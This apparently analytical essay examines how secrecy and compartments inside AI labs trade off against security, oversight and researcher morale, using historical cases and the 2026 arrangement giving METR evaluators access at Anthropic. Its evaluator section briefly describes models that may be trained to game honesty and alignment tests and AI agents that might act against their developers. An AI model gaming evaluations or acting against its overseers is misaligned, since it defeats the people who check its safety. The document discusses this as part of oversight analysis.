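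Nearly all the figures for the Skunk Works come from Lockheed or its engineers, who had an interest in selling its aircraft and honoring its founder. Nicolai wrote his paper for a conference on controlling the cost of weapons, where the audience would have welcomed a story about cheap aircraft. He listed DarkStar, a robotic spy plane, among the company's most significant achievements and praised its one-page specification, but the Pentagon canceled the plane less than two years later.

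Even a fair history of the Skunk Works would be an uncertain guide for AI labs, because an aircraft is easier to isolate than a research method. The team building the U-2 had its own design, shop and customer. If another Lockheed team was working on an airliner, neither needed the other's drawings every day. At an AI lab, a better way to train models might help every team. Keeping it within one team would leave the others training their models less efficiently, but sharing it with the whole lab would remove the protection of the compartment.

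Aircraft projects share methods too, so the difference isn't absolute. Johnson said the Blackbirds were the first aircraft to use the Skunk Works' technology for avoiding radar, and the unit later built Have Blue and the F-117. But engineers could reuse that knowledge because the same small organization worked on one aircraft after another. An AI lab that wanted the same advantage would have to put several projects in one compartment, which would again give each insider more to steal.

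Groves and Johnson also knew what they were trying to build. They could tell whether a bomb exploded or an aircraft reached its target speed, and could give each group a job that contributed to that result. An AI researcher may start with a vague idea and discover only later which model it improves, so Groves's rule would suit that work less well.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner uses the bomb's history to argue that AI labs should protect their methods much more strictly. He recounts how Enrico Fermi's measurements in 1940 suggested that graphite would work for slowing down neutrons in a reactor. Szilard urged Fermi not to publish, and Fermi reluctantly agreed. German scientists then made a faulty measurement and rejected graphite in favor of heavy water, which was very hard to get. Aschenbrenner says this mistake "ultimately doomed" the German program.

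Quist tells the same story more cautiously. He says Germany's program might have been significantly different if its scientists had seen the American results. But they might have found the error themselves, or failed anyway for lack of money and materials.

Fermi's decision not to publish his measurement is good evidence that withholding a single result can matter in a race, but it does little to support compartments inside a lab. The physicists hid their papers from Germany while still circulating them to some colleagues in the United States. A lab that stops publishing its methods but shares them among its researchers is following this example.

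Aschenbrenner expects that truly secure AI research will require government help, secure rooms for all research staff, constant monitoring and "rigid information siloing". This is closer to Groves's rule than to Oppenheimer's colloquia. He also argues that labs should tighten security gradually, because a sudden crackdown later would slow research much more. The physicists' experience partly supports this. They began by restricting their own papers in 1940, and Quist thinks that working on secret wartime projects made later controls seem less strange to them.

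In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang criticized the analogy, warning that a government race to build superintelligent AI could provoke other countries into hostile countermeasures. Groves faced less of this risk because Germany never knew enough about the project to try to stop it. A modern AI project would need enormous data centers, which are harder to hide than a laboratory in the desert, even if its methods stayed secret.

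Some people who had managed wartime science were skeptical of long-term secrecy too. Vannevar Bush, who led the government's research office, argued in 1945 that the country's strength would depend on scientific advances, which would come faster if knowledge spread. The Tolman Committee, which advised on what to declassify from the Manhattan Project, thought there were probably good reasons for tight control if war was likely within five or ten years. But it expected the same policy to "weaken us disastrously" about 20 years later.

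The committee's reasoning fits Aschenbrenner's argument because he expects the race to be decided within a few years. If he is right, a country can accept slower science later to keep its lead now, but if the race lasts for decades, the lost research will keep adding up and a policy that made sense in wartime will look much harder to justify.

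## Official inquiries into facts withheld from those who needed them

The managers of the Manhattan Project and the Skunk Works liked secrecy partly because it kept officials from interfering. But secrecy sometimes also keeps information from people who could have used it to prevent a disaster, and US investigators have examined several cases in which this may have happened. Outside evaluators who try to judge the risks from AI systems now face similar limits on what they can learn.

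### Two hijackers the CIA knew about

*The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004) examined the attacks of September 11, 2001. Its clearest example of a fact that stayed within one agency concerns Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, who helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

In January 2000, the CIA tracked Mihdhar to a meeting of suspected al-Qaeda members in Malaysia and learned that he had a US visa. In March, it learned that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The CIA didn't ask to put either man on a watchlist until late August 2001, and the FBI started looking for them only after that. The NSA also had information that would have helped identify Hazmi in January 2000, but nobody asked for it.

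The FBI also had trouble sharing facts internally. In July 2001, an agent in Phoenix warned headquarters that followers of Osama bin Laden might be training at American flight schools. A month later, agents in Minneapolis had not seen the warning when they investigated Zacarias Moussaoui, who had been learning to fly a jumbo jet.

Legal rules known as "the wall" separated intelligence from criminal investigations. In late August 2001, an FBI agent working on the bombing of the warship USS Cole asked to join the search for Khalid al-Mihdhar, who later became one of the 9/11 hijackers. Headquarters refused because the agent worked on criminal cases. The 9/11 Commission concluded that the rules would have allowed him to take part and that everyone involved had been confused about them. People who expect punishment for sharing too much tend to read restrictions broadly, so they may withhold information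 the rules allow them to share.

The commission blamed incentives that punished staff for disclosing secrets but not for withholding them. It also noted that need-to-know assumed someone could tell in advance who would need a fact. It wanted agencies to adopt a "need-to-share" culture. Analysts would first write each report in its most shareable form, keeping sources and methods separate, and a network would let people search across agencies while controlling access to each piece of data.

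Compartments explain only part of the failure, however. The CIA's inspector general later found that 50 to 60 people at the agency had read at least one cable about the two men's travel. None of them made sure that the information reached the FBI.

### How access widened and then narrowed

In December 2004, Congress created a director of national intelligence and ordered the president to set up a system for sharing information about terrorism. A 2009 intelligence directive went further and gave agencies a "responsibility to provide". Analysts were supposed to be able to find out that a report existed even if they had to request its contents.

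The State Department made its diplomatic cables available to other agencies on a secret-level network, from which Chelsea Manning later copied them. The department cut off that access after the leak. In 2011, President Obama ordered agencies to set up insider-threat programs and protect their networks better, but still told them to share information. The Pentagon tightened its controls again after Jack Teixeira's leak in 2023. The government kept much of the wider access but relied more on monitoring the people who had it.

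Wider access to facts doesn't guarantee that anyone will use them. On December 25, 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit. A White House review found that the government had enough information to have potentially stopped him, and that the relevant analysts had access to it but hadn't put it together. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) put the sharing of terrorism information on its list of high-risk government problems in 2005 and removed it in 2017, which suggests that the systems for sharing had improved, though nobody can count the attacks that the improvement prevented.

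### The Navy's A-12 bomber

The A-12 Avenger II was a special access program to develop a stealth bomber that could fly from aircraft carriers. In January 1988, the Navy gave McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics a fixed-price development contract with a ceiling of about $4.8 billion.

In April 1990, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that the Navy's A-12 attack aircraft program was going well. About five weeks later, the contractors told the Navy that the first flight would be late and costs would exceed the contract's ceiling price. The Navy asked one of its lawyers, Chester Paul Beach, to find out why Cheney hadn't known.

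Beach found that the contractors' cost reports had pointed to serious trouble for months. The Navy's program manager had relied on optimistic projections. A cost analyst in Cheney's department had forecast an overrun of about $1 billion, but the forecast didn't reach him before he spoke to Congress.

Special access made this kind of failure easier. In an ordinary program, cost analysts, auditors and engineers from many offices can look at the figures. In the A-12 program, each of them first had to be granted access, so fewer people could notice and report that the costs didn't add up or that the aircraft was becoming thousands of pounds too heavy. Those with access had few colleagues they could check the numbers with.

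But both the people who had the bad news and the officials who needed it were already on the access list. Beach put much of the blame on a culture that rewarded optimism, and warned that similar failures would happen again unless it changed. Another problem was that the contract set a price for an aircraft nobody yet knew how to build. The C-17 transport plane, which McDonnell Douglas was developing without such secrecy, also went more than $1 billion over a fixed-price contract. The F-117 was a special access program too, and it succeeded. On this evidence, compartments probably did more to delay the discovery of the A-12's problems than to cause them.

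Compartments may also have caused some of the A-12's technical problems. After Cheney canceled the plane in January 1991, the two companies argued in court that the government had withheld knowledge of stealth that it gained in earlier secret programs. If they were right, the government kept useful results from a team that was spending billions of dollars on the same problem. The Supreme Court ruled in *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011) that courts couldn't settle this claim without exposing state secrets, which prevented what might have been the best test of how much compartments can harm a weapons program.

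### Space systems that planners couldn't use

In January 2021, General John Hyten, then the second-highest-ranking US military officer, called the Defense Department's overclassification "unbelievably ridiculous". He had led the Air Force's space command, and many of his complaints concerned space. In some of them, he objected to secrecy from outsiders because a weapon can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it.

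Internal secrecy can also weaken war plans. Suppose a secret satellite can jam an enemy's radar. A commander whose planners aren't told about it will write a war plan without it, and may send aircraft to do the same job at greater risk. If the planners learn about the satellite only once a war begins, they won't have practiced using it. Allies are even less likely to know, since special access programs are normally limited to US citizens.

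In January 2024, the Defense Department announced that it had replaced its classification policy for space programs, then about 20 years old. John Plumb, the official in charge of space policy, said that moving information from special access to the ordinary top-secret level would be hugely valuable to the military and might later allow more sharing with allies. The new policy sets minimum levels of protection and leaves the military services to review their own programs, but it doesn't make the programs public. The department doesn't seem to have published how many programs have moved, so outsiders can't tell how much effect the policy has had.

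Auditors have found related problems, though not all of them come from secrecy. In *Defense Space Acquisitions* (2016), the GAO counted about 60 organizations involved in buying space systems and found that no single official below the top had authority over them all. In 2012, it found that the Defense Department had no complete list of its efforts to counter roadside bombs. The GAO identified 1,340 possible efforts, some of which overlapped. Most of these projects were not in special access programs, so a large organization can lose track of its own work even without compartments. Removing compartments wouldn't fix that unless someone also had the job of comparing projects.

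### Why evaluators need to see how a lab trained its model

Safety staff at an AI lab can learn a lot by testing a finished model, but they may misread the results if they don't know how the lab trained it. Suppose a team trains a model on questions much like those in the safety staff's honesty tests. The model will probably score well whether or not it is honest elsewhere. Testers who can't see the training data may not know to discount the score, and may approve the model.

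*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that AI companies publish results on alignment tests, but that it is currently hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the tests. Settling this often requires details of the training methods that labs most want to protect. A safety team therefore needs people on the access lists for those methods.

Some safety questions depend less on those secrets. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Secrecy became a much larger obstacle when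 METR tried to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

### METR's desks at Anthropic

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access", and on October 15 the company announced that it had begun doing so with METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this information and publish evidence and conclusions for everyone else.

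According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories of sensitive information set in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

Giving evaluators full access seems to add little security risk. In the imaginary lab with 20 secrets, six evaluators who could open everything would add a 0.6% chance each year of losing all 20, compared with 1% for the ten system administrators. Evaluators' access may be easier to justify than that of some administrators, because evaluators can spot dangers that the lab's own staff have missed or would rather not report.

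METR had been working at Anthropic since August 12 on a separate assessment of the company's research speed. It used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

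### What the extra access revealed

METR's earlier work shows how much an evaluator can do with less information. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, published in May 2026, said that an Anthropic report from February didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk of AI speeding up AI research. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff. An outsider can often spot a weak argument just by reading it, but needs more evidence to judge whether the conclusion is true.

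By the autumn, METR could compare the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private one. The public version stated that AI was making research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below two, said this was more likely to be too high than too low, and described a factor above two as plausible. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that research had sped up by a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate on that indicator, but "about two" would have been more informative.

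This difference mattered because Anthropic uses a threshold as an early warning of risks from automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the warning threshold. Anyone who read only the public version would have had much less reason to suspect that they had crossed it.

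METR's access still had limits. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR worked from records and interviews without asking to try unreleased models. Anthropic could also narrow the examination while it was under way. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR hadn't reached a conclusion on this by then, so dropping the check isn't evidence that Anthropic was hiding a bad result.

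### Evidence that only the evaluators can see

The terms for publishing METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) allowed broader redactions than those Anthropic announced for the embedded team. According to the assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could say when a redaction mattered to its conclusions.

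A blinded drug trial also keeps its results from nearly everyone except the overseers, but normally only until the trial ends. Other experts can then check the overseers' judgment. METR's account contains no promise that the redacted evidence will ever be released. Anthropic could commit to releasing it after a year or two, when much of it might no longer help a competitor.

Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, gives three reasons for publishing the evidence behind a judgment: other companies can copy practices that work, outside scientists can help set standards, and everyone can tell a good evaluator from a friendly or careless one. She accepts that evaluators will have to leave some things out, but how much is disputed. Anthropic has a real interest in secrecy because estimates of algorithmic progress could show rivals where to look, but the public has to take METR's word on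 the questions where its judgment matters most.

Before the embedded team started, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR's word isn't enough, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research center that hosts some lab staff. One member of the team assessing Anthropic's research speed had declined a job offer from the company, and METR sensibly had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models, but it admitted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access. Gyges's point about authority is the hardest to answer, because even an honest evaluator can't inspect a company that withdraws its access.

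Talking to evaluators can also be risky for lab staff, as OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 suggests. Even evaluators who work inside the lab depend on employees who know which documents to request.

### A parliamentary committee asks for the full report

In late November 2026, the House of Commons committee that covers business and technology asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused on December 4. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify, and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

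The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day. He accepted that Anthropic had a case for not publishing the material, but argued that it could still give the committee a confidential copy, and asked for one by December 11. US defense programs already work this way, since a few senior legislators can see even the waived ones. These legislators can't tell the public what they learn, but they don't have to rely entirely on the people running the program or on inspectors those people chose.

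The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of legal powers to inspect models and the lack of independent checks on safety claims among the gaps in UK regulation. Anthropic has promised a proposal by December 15 on how governments can support embedded evaluators. Anthropic says it will cover who pays the evaluators, what access they need and how to protect their independence.

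Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks. Bank examiners have legal powers, so a bank can't drop an inconvenient check or end the visit. Giving AI evaluators similar powers would address much of Gyges's criticism. A proposal to do so would also need to specify who decides on redactions, because an evaluator with a legal right to see everything could still publish a conclusion that nobody else can check.

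## What researchers say and do about secrecy: pay, morale and departures

Skilled researchers can usually find another employer, so secrecy can raise a lab's costs or lead staff to leave, even if it never slows a project. Those who stay may feel less responsible for protecting secrets their employer won't share with them.

Economists have measured what scientists will give up to publish, which concerns secrecy toward outsiders. Nobody seems to have estimated what researchers would give up to see their colleagues' work.

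### What it costs to stop a scientist publishing

Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, studied postdoctoral biologists who had several job offers at once and found that jobs that let them do more science tended to pay less, even among employers outside universities. The result appeared only when Stern compared offers to the same person. Comparing average pay at open and secretive companies would be misleading, because the best scientists may get both more money and more freedom. But if one biologist can choose between $90,000 with the right to publish and $100,000 without it, her ability can't explain the gap.

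That is an average, and people differ a great deal. For *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (2014), Sauermann and Roach surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates about to look for work. Almost no salary would persuade some of them to give up publishing, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up without extra pay.

A secretive company may pay very little extra if it hires only a few people. Suppose one candidate would stop publishing for no extra pay, a second wants an extra $10,000 a year and a third wants an extra $50,000. A company that needs only one of them can hire the first at no extra cost, but a company that needs all three must pay at least $60,000 more a year, or $150,000 if it gives everyone the same raise.

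Candidates who rated their own ability highly, or who had trained at top institutions, wanted more money to give up publishing. In *The Price of Silence*, an earlier study of 1,400 junior life scientists, Sauermann and Roach warned that companies recruiting people who don't care about publishing may end up with a less able workforce.

Scientists also publish for different reasons. One who mainly wants to impress future employers may accept lower pay now but expect a raise later, or leave once her papers have attracted a better offer. A lab that bans publication could give her some of the same recognition by showing her work to colleagues, but if it also puts that work in a compartment, perhaps only 50 people will ever know what she did. A publication ban and a compartment together could therefore bother her more than either would alone.

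AI labs can afford to pay researchers a lot to accept secrecy. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for top researchers drove pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An extra $50,000 is only 0.5% of a $10 million package. High pay makes it hard to see how much researchers dislike secrecy, because those who hate the restrictions may stay for the money. Staff who own shares also have a reason to like secrecy, since a leak could make their shares less valuable.

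### Rules that weaken the duty to keep secrets

Hannah (2005), in *Should I Keep a Secret?*, interviewed 111 employees of two high-tech organizations about two kinds of rules. Access rules limit who has access to a trade secret, while handling rules cover how to protect one. Employees who knew more about the handling rules felt a stronger duty to protect secrets, but those who knew more about the access rules felt a weaker one. These relationships depended on how strictly employees thought the company enforced the rules.

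Employees may take a locked folder as a sign that the company doesn't trust them, and instructions for handling a secret as a sign that it does. But the study can't establish whether the access rules or the low loyalty came first. Employees who already felt little loyalty might have run into the rules more often, perhaps because they tried to open things they didn't need. The study also measured how people felt, not whether they leaked.

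Resentment would have to be severe to cancel the protection that compartments give. In the lab with 20 secrets, it would have to raise each person's yearly chance of leaking from 0.1% to about 2%. A much smaller rise could still matter among the ten system administrators.

How managers present the rules may help. According to strategy+business' *Listen Do You Want to Know a Secret*, employees tend to see access limits and secrecy agreements as confusing, invasive or heavy-handed, and managers do better if they make secrecy part of everyone's job. For example, a lab could explain to Dr. Chen why she can't see ALPINE's recipe and give her someone to ask when a summary isn't enough.

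### Morale at the weapons laboratories

In March 1999, Los Alamos dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a nuclear weapons scientist whom investigators suspected of spying for China. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before pleading guilty to one count of mishandling secret information, and the judge apologized to him. Meanwhile, the Energy Department, which owns the laboratory, tightened security at its sites and began giving scientists polygraph tests.

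Then, in 2000, two hard drives containing weapons data went missing at Los Alamos. Baker and Hamilton, two former members of Congress, investigated the disappearance in *Science and Security*. They agreed that there had been a real security lapse and that losing the data would have been extremely damaging. But they also found that the incident had a "devastating effect" on morale and productivity, and that the climate had become incompatible with good science. The American Institute of Physics reported their warning that the laboratories' ability to attract and keep top people was at serious risk. It also noted that scientists strongly objected to polygraphs, which Congress was about to require for roughly 5,000 more employees.

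In October 2000, the energy secretary set up a commission under John Hamre, a former deputy secretary of defense, to study the problem more broadly. *Science and Security at Risk*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that its 19 members came from intelligence and law enforcement as well as science, so their views weren't only those of unhappy physicists. The commission looked at all the department's laboratories because the new measures had also affected those that did mostly unclassified research.

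The Hamre Commission reported in May 2002 that the department's policies risked harming both its security and its science, according to Scorcia (2002). Bourge (2002), in *Security imperils research at govt. labs*, adds that the commission thought the emphasis on security was endangering scientific creativity. Hamre didn't think the department had to choose between security and science. In *Science and Security in the 21st Century*, the commission recommended making line managers responsible for security, as they already were for safety. A manager who added a security rule would also have to answer for the research it delayed. The department said it had begun carrying out 39 of the commission's 45 recommendations, according to AIP.

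These reports are weak evidence against compartments. Los Alamos scientists had worked under need-to-know rules for more than half a century, and the new complaints were largely about polygraphs, investigations and suspicion. Many Asian American scientists also believed that investigators had singled Lee out because of his ancestry. Scientists who accepted limits on what they could read may have been much less willing to be treated as suspects. A lab that adds compartments and heavy monitoring at the same time may find it hard to tell which is driving people away.

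### Dragonfly and Google's need-to-know rules

Google's staff reacted badly to secrecy partly because they were used to openness. In August 2018, The Intercept revealed that Google was developing a censored search engine for China, code-named Dragonfly, which only a few hundred employees knew about. About 1,400 employees signed a letter complaining that they lacked the information to make ethical decisions about their own work. Jack Poulson, a research scientist, resigned in protest.

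The letter raised a problem that pay can't solve. An engineer who improves a general search tool may be helping a project she would refuse to join, and a compartment stops her from finding out. The Intercept also reported that Dragonfly's leaders had limited what Google's privacy and security reviewers could see and question, which is more serious than harm to morale. Google told the Senate in July 2019 that it had ended the project.

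The signatories were less than 2% of Google's workforce, and many of them objected to censorship as well as secrecy. Employees who thought a secret project was normal had no reason to write a letter. But the reaction does show that internal secrecy can fail in an open company, since enough people knew about Dragonfly for the story to reach a reporter.

In May 2019, Google's chief lawyer reminded staff that they could lose their jobs for opening need-to-know documents without a business reason. That November, the company fired four employees, accusing them of searching for and sharing material outside their jobs. The four had been involved in workplace activism and said Google was punishing them for it. In 2020, the US labor board's prosecutors accused the company of unlawfully monitoring and firing some workers. When a company has long encouraged staff to browse internal documents, a new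 limit can look like an excuse to fire troublemakers, even if it has a good security purpose.

### Apple lets its AI researchers publish

Apple's silos were well established before it needed large numbers of AI researchers. In 2015, the machine learning professor Richard Zemel told Bloomberg that Apple was "off the scale" in its secrecy. Its researchers attended conferences but could say little about their work, so new graduates who wanted an academic reputation had good reason to go elsewhere.

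In December 2016, Apple's head of AI research, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, announced that its researchers could publish. Their first paper appeared that month and shared a best paper award at a major computer vision conference the following year. Apple later hired John Giannandrea and Ian Goodfellow from Google. The change probably helped Apple recruit, but Apple was also offering a lot of money and important jobs, so we can't tell from these two hires how much the change helped.

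Apple let its researchers talk to outsiders about selected results but kept its project silos. If this was enough to satisfy the people it wanted to hire, many AI researchers may care more about their public reputation than about seeing all their colleagues' work.

More recent departures don't settle the question. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that over 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, but it attributes top researchers' moves mainly to pay, computing power, influence and the freedom to choose a technical approach. John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize for his work at Google DeepMind, moved in 2026 to Anthropic, which has restricted access to its best training methods since 2023. His move is only one case, but Anthropic's compartments evidently don't keep every leading scientist away.

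Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal code names to get confidential information from job candidates. An interviewer who knows a project's code name can ask a candidate about that specific project.

Turnover also weakens compartments. If the lab with 20 secrets loses 5% of its staff each year, each team of 50 loses two or three people who know its secret. If strict rules raise turnover to 10%, each team loses about five. Most of those who leave may keep quiet, but a lab that wants to protect its methods has a security reason, as well as a financial one, to keep its researchers happy.

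### OpenAI's economists and what they could publish

Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher at OpenAI, left in September 2025 after becoming frustrated with limits on publication. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarizes a WIRED report, he wrote in a farewell message that his team was torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. At least one other member of the team left. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research, also said when he left a year earlier that it was hard to publish on all the subjects that mattered to him.

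OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that the company shouldn't avoid hard subjects but had to take responsibility for outcomes because it was building the technology it studied.

This dispute was about unwelcome findings, such as job losses, rather than training methods that a competitor could copy. A researcher may accept that she can't publish a valuable algorithm but object strongly if her employer won't let her publish evidence that its product harms people. Counting objections to both kinds of restriction together would make ordinary security rules look more unpopular than they are. The complaint about OpenAI's tents, that staff got either everything or nothing, is one of the few public remarks from inside an AI lab about limits on sharing information among colleagues.

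### Three dismissals in October 2026

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, which Balesni had also worked on.

OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said each had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI hasn't published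 the details.

The researchers' versions come from their social media posts and from a letter they sent to OpenAI's safety oversight groups.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | Researcher's response |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations | He removed sensitive details and never shared the company's intellectual property |
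| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked |

Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI gave Korbak the reason for his firing only verbally. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that Wang accidentally clicked on a sensitive email and told the executive within minutes. If so, access that expired automatically would have prevented the problem. The three also deny being the source of a September news article about OpenAI's Astra model.

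Outsiders can't tell who is right. The researchers have good reason to defend their reputations and may not know everything the investigation found. The company has good reason to deny punishing safety work, and it may be unable to publish its evidence for legal or privacy reasons.

The dismissals could discourage open disagreement even if OpenAI was right. Staff may share less if they risk punishment only for disclosing too much, as at the agencies the 9/11 Commission studied. Staff who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell how to avoid doing the same. Korbak and colleagues write that conduct considered normal a month earlier had apparently become grounds for dismissal, and ask OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups.

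According to NPR, an OpenAI research leader told staff in a memo that the company didn't dismiss people for raising concerns and strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations. These included keeping OpenAI's promise to give outside evaluators access similar to employees'. Staff may not believe the memo, and nobody has published a measure of the chilling effect, such as how many safety concerns employees raised before and after the dismissals.

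Researchers at the leading labs can still be unusually outspoken. Curi describes staff who publicly criticize their employers, and reports that OpenAI's president dropped a planned $25 million political donation after some researchers criticized the group that would have received it. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety that September, several colleagues who stayed publicly endorsed his concerns, so the company's compartments evidently hadn't stopped them from speaking out on other subjects.

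### Staff who want tighter controls

Some employees complain that their organizations protect too little information. FBI agents in New York kept sensitive files off the bureau's shared database because they didn't trust its limits on access. Leopold Aschenbrenner has said that while at OpenAI he wrote a memo calling its security badly inadequate, and that managers were unhappy when he shared it with board members. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, accusing him of leaking, and said his security concerns were not the reason. He said the alleged leak was a document of safety ideas that he had sent to outside researchers after removing anything sensitive.

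Researchers can want both strict protection for training methods and open discussion of safety. Korbak and colleagues want more contact with outside experts, but they also object to the September leak about Astra, which they say undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for models that are hard to monitor.

People who are content with the rules rarely write open letters, and people who dislike the rules may stay quiet to protect their jobs and shares. A lab could learn more from an anonymous survey with separate questions about publishing, access to colleagues' work and monitoring. It could also use Stern's method and ask candidates with several offers which restrictions, if any, affected their choice.
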